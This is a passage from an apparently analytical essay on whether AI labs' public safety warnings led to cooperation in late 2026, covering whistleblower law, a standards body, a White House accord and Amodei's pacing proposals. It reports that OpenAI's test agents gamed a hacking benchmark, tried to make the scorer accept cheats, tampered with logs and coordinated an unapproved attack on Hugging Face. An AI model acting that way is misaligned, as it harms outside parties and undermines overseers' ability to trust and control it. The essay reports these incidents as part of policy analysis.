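Staff moves between companies give this idea some support. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed the 2024 letter as current or former OpenAI staff, and by July 2026 both were working at Anthropic, as was Leike. Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he resigned.

Besides its leaders' warnings, Anthropic has money, powerful models for safety researchers to study, and many of their friends on staff. Musk was warning about AI before Amodei ran a company, yet Musk's lab was the one missing from the pacing statement. A chief executive's warnings don't seem to attract many safety researchers if the company offers them little else.

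A company's public warnings about catastrophic risk also give employees and allies a standard to judge it by. The warnings may attract people and later give them a reason to leave. Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it and raced anyway. In November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic, by then a public company worth $1 trillion, as losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it.

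Trust in a company can depend on things other than its views on catastrophe. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, who moderately trusted most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest but had little trust in Facebook, now Meta. Its privacy scandals are a more likely reason than anything it had said about extinction. In the Movchan poll, many workers said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position. Nearly a quarter also thought their employer exaggerated what its AI could do, so some workers might consider a less alarming position more honest.

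### Do staff push their leaders?

Researchers at the top labs have unusual bargaining power because few people can do their work. An OpenAI investor told Curi (*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, 2026) that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Greg Brockman also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

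An OpenAI spokesperson disputed part of this account, telling Curi that debate inside the company was healthy but that its policy positions depended on what it saw in its own technology. Other people close to the labs pointed to the political backlash against AI, which had made some regulation look inevitable and gave companies a reason to help write it. Companies can also influence what their staff say. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the staff's pacing statement.

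Brockman's cancelled donation is the most persuasive example, because the researchers had objected to that group and the decision involved money rather than a public statement. Staff pressure is only one of several plausible causes of the broader change in OpenAI's position. The employees who told Curi about their influence also had a motive to believe it was large.

Staff can help rivals trust each other even when they don't change their leaders' minds. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its model, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter supporting limits like Anthropic's. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused officials of dividing the companies through fear that a competitor would give in, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". In the two-lab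 game, such a letter raises *q*, each lab's confidence that its rival will also hold back. It may also raise *k*, the penalty for breaking a promise, because a chief executive who cheated on a pacing agreement would have to explain it to scientists the company can't easily replace.

### Legal protection for people who report dangers

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. The signatories of the 2024 letter objected that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large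 developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and notices something alarming may therefore have to rely on more general laws. This gap is significant because anyone working with a model could be the first to see it misbehave. In September 2026, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* listed recent cases of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

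SB 53 also protects reports to only a few recipients. Coxon's posts on X would not have qualified, and neither would a warning to a counterpart at a rival lab. The 2024 signatories wanted staff to be able to take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but the act doesn't list one. A safety researcher who thinks an outside evaluator needs to see something still has to get the company's permission or risk dismissal.

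## From warnings to agreements, July to December 2026

The second half of 2026 comes closest to a natural test of whether public warnings lead AI companies to cooperate. Leaders of rival labs called for a slowdown, their companies began working together, and the order of events is fairly clear. But an accident, an American election campaign and preparations for two very large share sales happened in the same months, and any of these could have influenced the companies.

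| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Demis Hassabis proposes an American standards body for frontier AI |
| 7–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| By late August | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are holding safety talks in private |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree |
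| 15 September | OpenAI reveals the talks |
| 24 September | The Information reports that the three companies plan a standards authority |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| November | Anthropic and OpenAI release new flagship models, and Amodei proposes a law |
| Early December | Several companies sign the Dumfries House Principles |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with each agent in its own locked environment. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, later investigated what went wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make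 the scoring program accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

About 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 7 and 13 July. They organised it through a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days in total investigating on OpenAI's premises and focused mostly on that one week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's text as reposted by beSpacific. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Six days is a short time to reconstruct the behaviour of so many agents, but OpenAI had admitted outside investigators because of the accident at least two weeks before Amodei asked every lab to admit evaluators.

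A rival can dismiss a chief executive's warning as self-serving. An attack on an outside company that independent investigators have examined is harder to dismiss, especially when the rival trains similar agents. The accident therefore gave all the labs shared evidence of the danger, which no leader's speech could have done. It didn't settle how they should respond, and Altman and Zuckerberg drew opposite lessons from their companies' accidents.

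### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought the Hugging Face attack could have been far worse, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier company to act as if the accident had been its own.

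Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. By 2026 the models could do both, and researchers could learn from the models' failures. He believed that an extra year or two of this research, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

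Amodei's plan had three steps. In the first, labs would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He said that some of this would need government support to be legal. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could complete only the first step alone, and that step would not in itself slow AI progress.

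The replies came within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis also supported the call. Berkowitz described their new position as putting safety ahead of growth, even at a cost. But Musk and Hassabis gave up nothing by agreeing, and Altman's only specific commitment was to admit evaluators as well. Musk also had a business reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres.

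Amodei's essay didn't change Altman's position much, though it may have made it easier for him to say "slow down" so plainly. Days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had published a long policy statement by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), the company called for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would work with other frontier labs with or without government support. Lehane also wanted international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". In July, both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the staff statement on pacing, as Mowshowitz noted the day after its publication.

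Altman later wrote that by pacing he meant progress that would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. A lab can meet that standard while moving as fast as it did last year, or faster.

### Talks that had already begun

Three days after the essay, Lehane disclosed OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google and said they had run for several weeks, so they must have begun by about late August. He had a reason to say so, because it made OpenAI look like a leader instead of a company responding to its rival's essay. But The Information also reported that the talks predated Amodei's public call.

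The main proposal under discussion came from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who in July suggested a body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. OpenAI said that it, Anthropic and Google were working on the proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis wanted the body to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of its funding, since it would need a lot of computing power and staff whom the labs would otherwise hire.

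On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a regulator of this kind. This convergence probably began before the disclosure, since two days is very little time for it to develop.

The three companies tentatively call their organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The fullest account of the plan is by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 that draws on The Information's reporting. The authority would:

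- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how labs should carry out promises they have already made voluntarily
- accredit independent auditors.

The third task could matter a good deal, because earlier promises were vague and therefore easy to abandon. But the planners hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself, how it would divide that work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or who could join. They had discussed several prominent candidates to lead it, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. Some people on the list had not yet heard from the organisers.

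The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李, the White House considered one and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If that account is right, two leaders who played down the danger helped replace a proposed public regulator with private coordination among the companies.

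This change weakens the comparison with FINRA. A brokerage generally has to join FINRA to do business with the American public, and a government agency supervises FINRA. A lab could decline to join the new authority. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the plans set out no enforcement powers. By early December, the companies did not seem to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members.

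### The White House accord

The companies calling for a slowdown were in an awkward political position. On 14 September Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". On 29 September he hosted the companies' leaders at the White House and signed a safety agreement with them.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company leaders who signed: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all artificial intelligence, so the title doesn't mean that the accord covers only future systems. Its text fills one page and describes four layers of control:

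1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

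The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which gave their cooperation some official approval. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", says that laws might eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties or penalties. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models.

Leaders with very different views of the danger could therefore sign the same accord. Two weeks earlier, Huang had called predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible", and Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown. Both signed beside Amodei, who told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A rival could not tell from the signatures which companies were worried.

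Trump had good reasons to want an agreement in September. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cited a poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Local opposition to data centres was also becoming a problem for Republicans before the 3 November elections. A voluntary accord let Trump respond without restricting an industry whose executives and investors were among his political group's largest donors. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president openly preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

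The next agreement came from Britain. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had signed ten principles for responsible development. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles invited the parties to Dumfries House in Scotland. This was the second set of voluntary principles in ten weeks, so companies evidently found it easy to agree on general aims.

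### Amodei's proposals for a law

In Part 2 of his essay, published in November, Amodei turned from agreements between companies to legislation. He proposed five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators must be able to work inside the labs.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
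5. The law must provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

The fourth principle would constrain the companies most directly. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Evaluators could use that time to look for faults that the model might pass on to its successor. An evaluator inside the company could also check whether it had waited the full period, which wouldn't be possible with a general call for restraint.

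Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and hoped to formalise them over time. The best documented of these steps is METR's work inside the company, which directly serves the third principle and helps with the second but doesn't limit Anthropic's speed.

He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent with Anthropic's June offer of a conditional pause only if he meant a pause of the whole field, or one without verification. A rival that had taken the offer seriously might reasonably wonder how much of it still applied. The federal bill Anthropic circulated in October, which safety advocates thought too weak, had already raised similar doubts.

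### The critics

Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, thought Amodei was probably sincere but should not be the one to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

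Karpf also had a practical objection to embedded evaluators. Unlike bank supervisors, they could not rely on the threat of government fines. They would work beside engineers earning several times as much, and he expected many of the evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the lab. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

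Karpf's general point soon gained some support. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A second layer of internal checks does little good if executives can ignore it. Karpf wanted public authorities to set the rules, and cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the commission could enforce existing law much more aggressively. But the president at the time was telling the companies to police themselves. For a lab that feared an accident within a year, a private agreement was probably the only kind available in September.

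People inside the industry objected for different reasons. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. These critics also have commercial interests, but the plans for the standards authority support part of their complaint. According to 李, some people in the industry feared the authority would become a barrier to entry that kept open-source developers from helping to set the standards.

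Huang said the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". That is a fair criticism of anyone who states the prediction with confidence, since nobody has observed such an event. It is a weaker answer to Amodei's warning about swarms of agents, which he extrapolated from an attack that had just happened. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that labs use to train models, so it would lose business if the labs slowed down.

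David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. His view raises the question of why the labs would need a law or a rival's consent to slow down if they can take responsibility voluntarily. ABC News similarly observed that the leading labs could in theory slow development of their own models at any time.

The labs usually answer that a company that slows down alone just loses its place. That is a good argument against a long pause, but a weaker one against a small delay. When Amodei discussed a speed limit on self-improving AI that rival countries might accept, he wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. A lab that slowed down alone would lose more than a country under a mutual limit. But if a company really loses little by slowing down slightly,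 Anthropic could do so now and publish the result, which would be a better signal than another essay.

### The argument from China

The most common argument in Washington against pacing was that China would use the time to catch up. Amodei accepted part of it. He wanted the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while it sought safety agreements, so that American labs would have enough of a lead to proceed more cautiously.

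Whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on how large the lead is. Casper and Mindermann estimate a lead of three to twelve months over the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by that long, it would use up most or all of a three-month lead, but at most a quarter of a twelve-month lead. The law would require the wait before each new generation of models, so the delays could add up. The loss would be smaller if labs used the time for other improvements, or if Chinese developers depend on copying American models and would slow down too.

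Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent, though compliance would be harder to verify.

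Governments made a little progress. The White House took steps around the Chinese president's visit in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But on 2 October, days after Trump had signed the accord with American companies, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had refused to go much further. The third step of Amodei's plan therefore had no willing leader in Washington, and opponents of the second step could still say that China had promised nothing.

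### Whether any lab slowed down

On 23 September Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. That month, the Chinese news service that published 李's article also ran a headline in which Amodei said Anthropic would slow its development for safety reasons.

Their release schedules show no sign of it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September and announced two successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. ARC Prize verified that Astra, running in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, was the first model to score 100% on its reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3. Frontier models had scored under 1% when the test appeared in March. At its developer conference on 29 September, the day of the accord, OpenAI had also introduced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

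These releases don't prove that the promises were false. The labs had probably done much of the work on their November models before September, so a slowdown that began after the essay might not show in releases until 2027. Amodei defined pacing as taking adequate time for safety, not as halting training. Altman's definition only requires a lab to move more slowly than it could have, and nobody outside the lab knows how fast it could have moved.

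Better evidence would come from inside the labs. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This is evidence against a return to the earlier pace, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic chose to go slower than it could have. A company could settle this by letting evaluators report how much time passed between the end of each model's training and its first use in AI research. None of the four labs that endorsed a slower pace seems to have published such a figure.

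The clearest delay was OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August, a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. It followed the break-in by OpenAI's own agents and came about a month before Amodei's call, so it is evidence that accidents can slow a lab, at least briefly.

### Four explanations

Four explanations could account for the events of these months. In the table, "both" means the public warnings and the cooperation.

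| Explanation | Expected order | Expected participants | Expected content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warnings caused the cooperation | Cooperation starts after the warnings | Companies whose leaders gave or endorsed the warnings | Measures the warnings proposed |
| The accident caused both | Both start after mid-July | Companies that had similar accidents | Containing agents and reporting incidents |
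| Political pressure caused both | Both follow public anger or official demands | Whoever the government wants, whatever they believe | Visible measures that officials will accept |
| Commercial interest caused both | Both come when they help a share sale or hold back competitors | The leading labs, without their closest competitors | Rules that the leaders already meet |

The three-company talks were already under way when Amodei published his September essay, so the essay can't have started them. Earlier statements could have, such as Hassabis's July proposal, to which OpenAI traced the standards body. But Hassabis proposed a design, which the companies could have used after deciding to cooperate for other reasons. There is stronger evidence that the essay influenced the use of embedded evaluators, which Altman promised in direct reply to it.

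The order of events fits well with the idea that the accident prompted the talks. OpenAI disclosed it in July, the talks were under way by late August, and Amodei named it as one of his two reasons for writing. The measures fit too, since the proposed standards authority would set rules for reporting incidents, and under the White House accord companies are to make sure their models don't hack other systems. But the accident doesn't explain well who took part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems, yet Meta did not join the talks, and Google, which had disclosed no such incident, did.

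Politics best explains the accord. Trump assembled companies that disagreed about the danger, and a few weeks before an election they signed a text mild enough for all of them to accept. White House pressure also helps explain why the standards authority would be private. But that pressure can't explain the calls to slow down, which Trump opposed. Public anger might explain them, since it rose sharply after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But by then OpenAI's chief scientist had already publicly supported slowing down, and the three companies were already talking.

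The list of founders gives some support to the commercial explanation. The three companies planning the authority are leading labs, and 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in its first round of assessments. Being left out could spare those developers a burden, but it would also leave the founders to write standards that might bind them later. Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants the law to require.

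The stock market's reaction is evidence against the simplest version, in which warnings are advertising. Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, reported that AI companies' shares fell after the calls. Investors evidently thought a slowdown might happen and would cost money. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly listed yet, so other companies' shareholders bore the immediate loss, but both companies hoped to sell shares in the same market. OpenAI then postponed its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". By Karpf's test of sincerity, Altman did better than Amodei, although Karpf trusts him less. The postponement was not a complete sacrifice, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

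The accident is therefore the most likely reason the talks became urgent, and Hassabis's proposal gave them a direction. Commercial interest better explains what the companies left out. They agreed to audits, meetings and common standards, all of which a leading lab can afford, but set no joint limit on the speed of development.

Meta is the best comparison for judging what effect public positions had. One of its models had hacked another company, as OpenAI's agents had, and Meta faced the same president and the same angry public. It signed the White House accord but stayed out of the three-company talks, and neither the hack nor the politics easily explains its absence. Zuckerberg's public opposition to a slowdown could, because the other three companies had little reason to plan common limits with a company that rejected the idea. But Meta was also behind the leaders and had built much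 of its strategy on releasing models openly, which may explain both Zuckerberg's opposition and Meta's absence.
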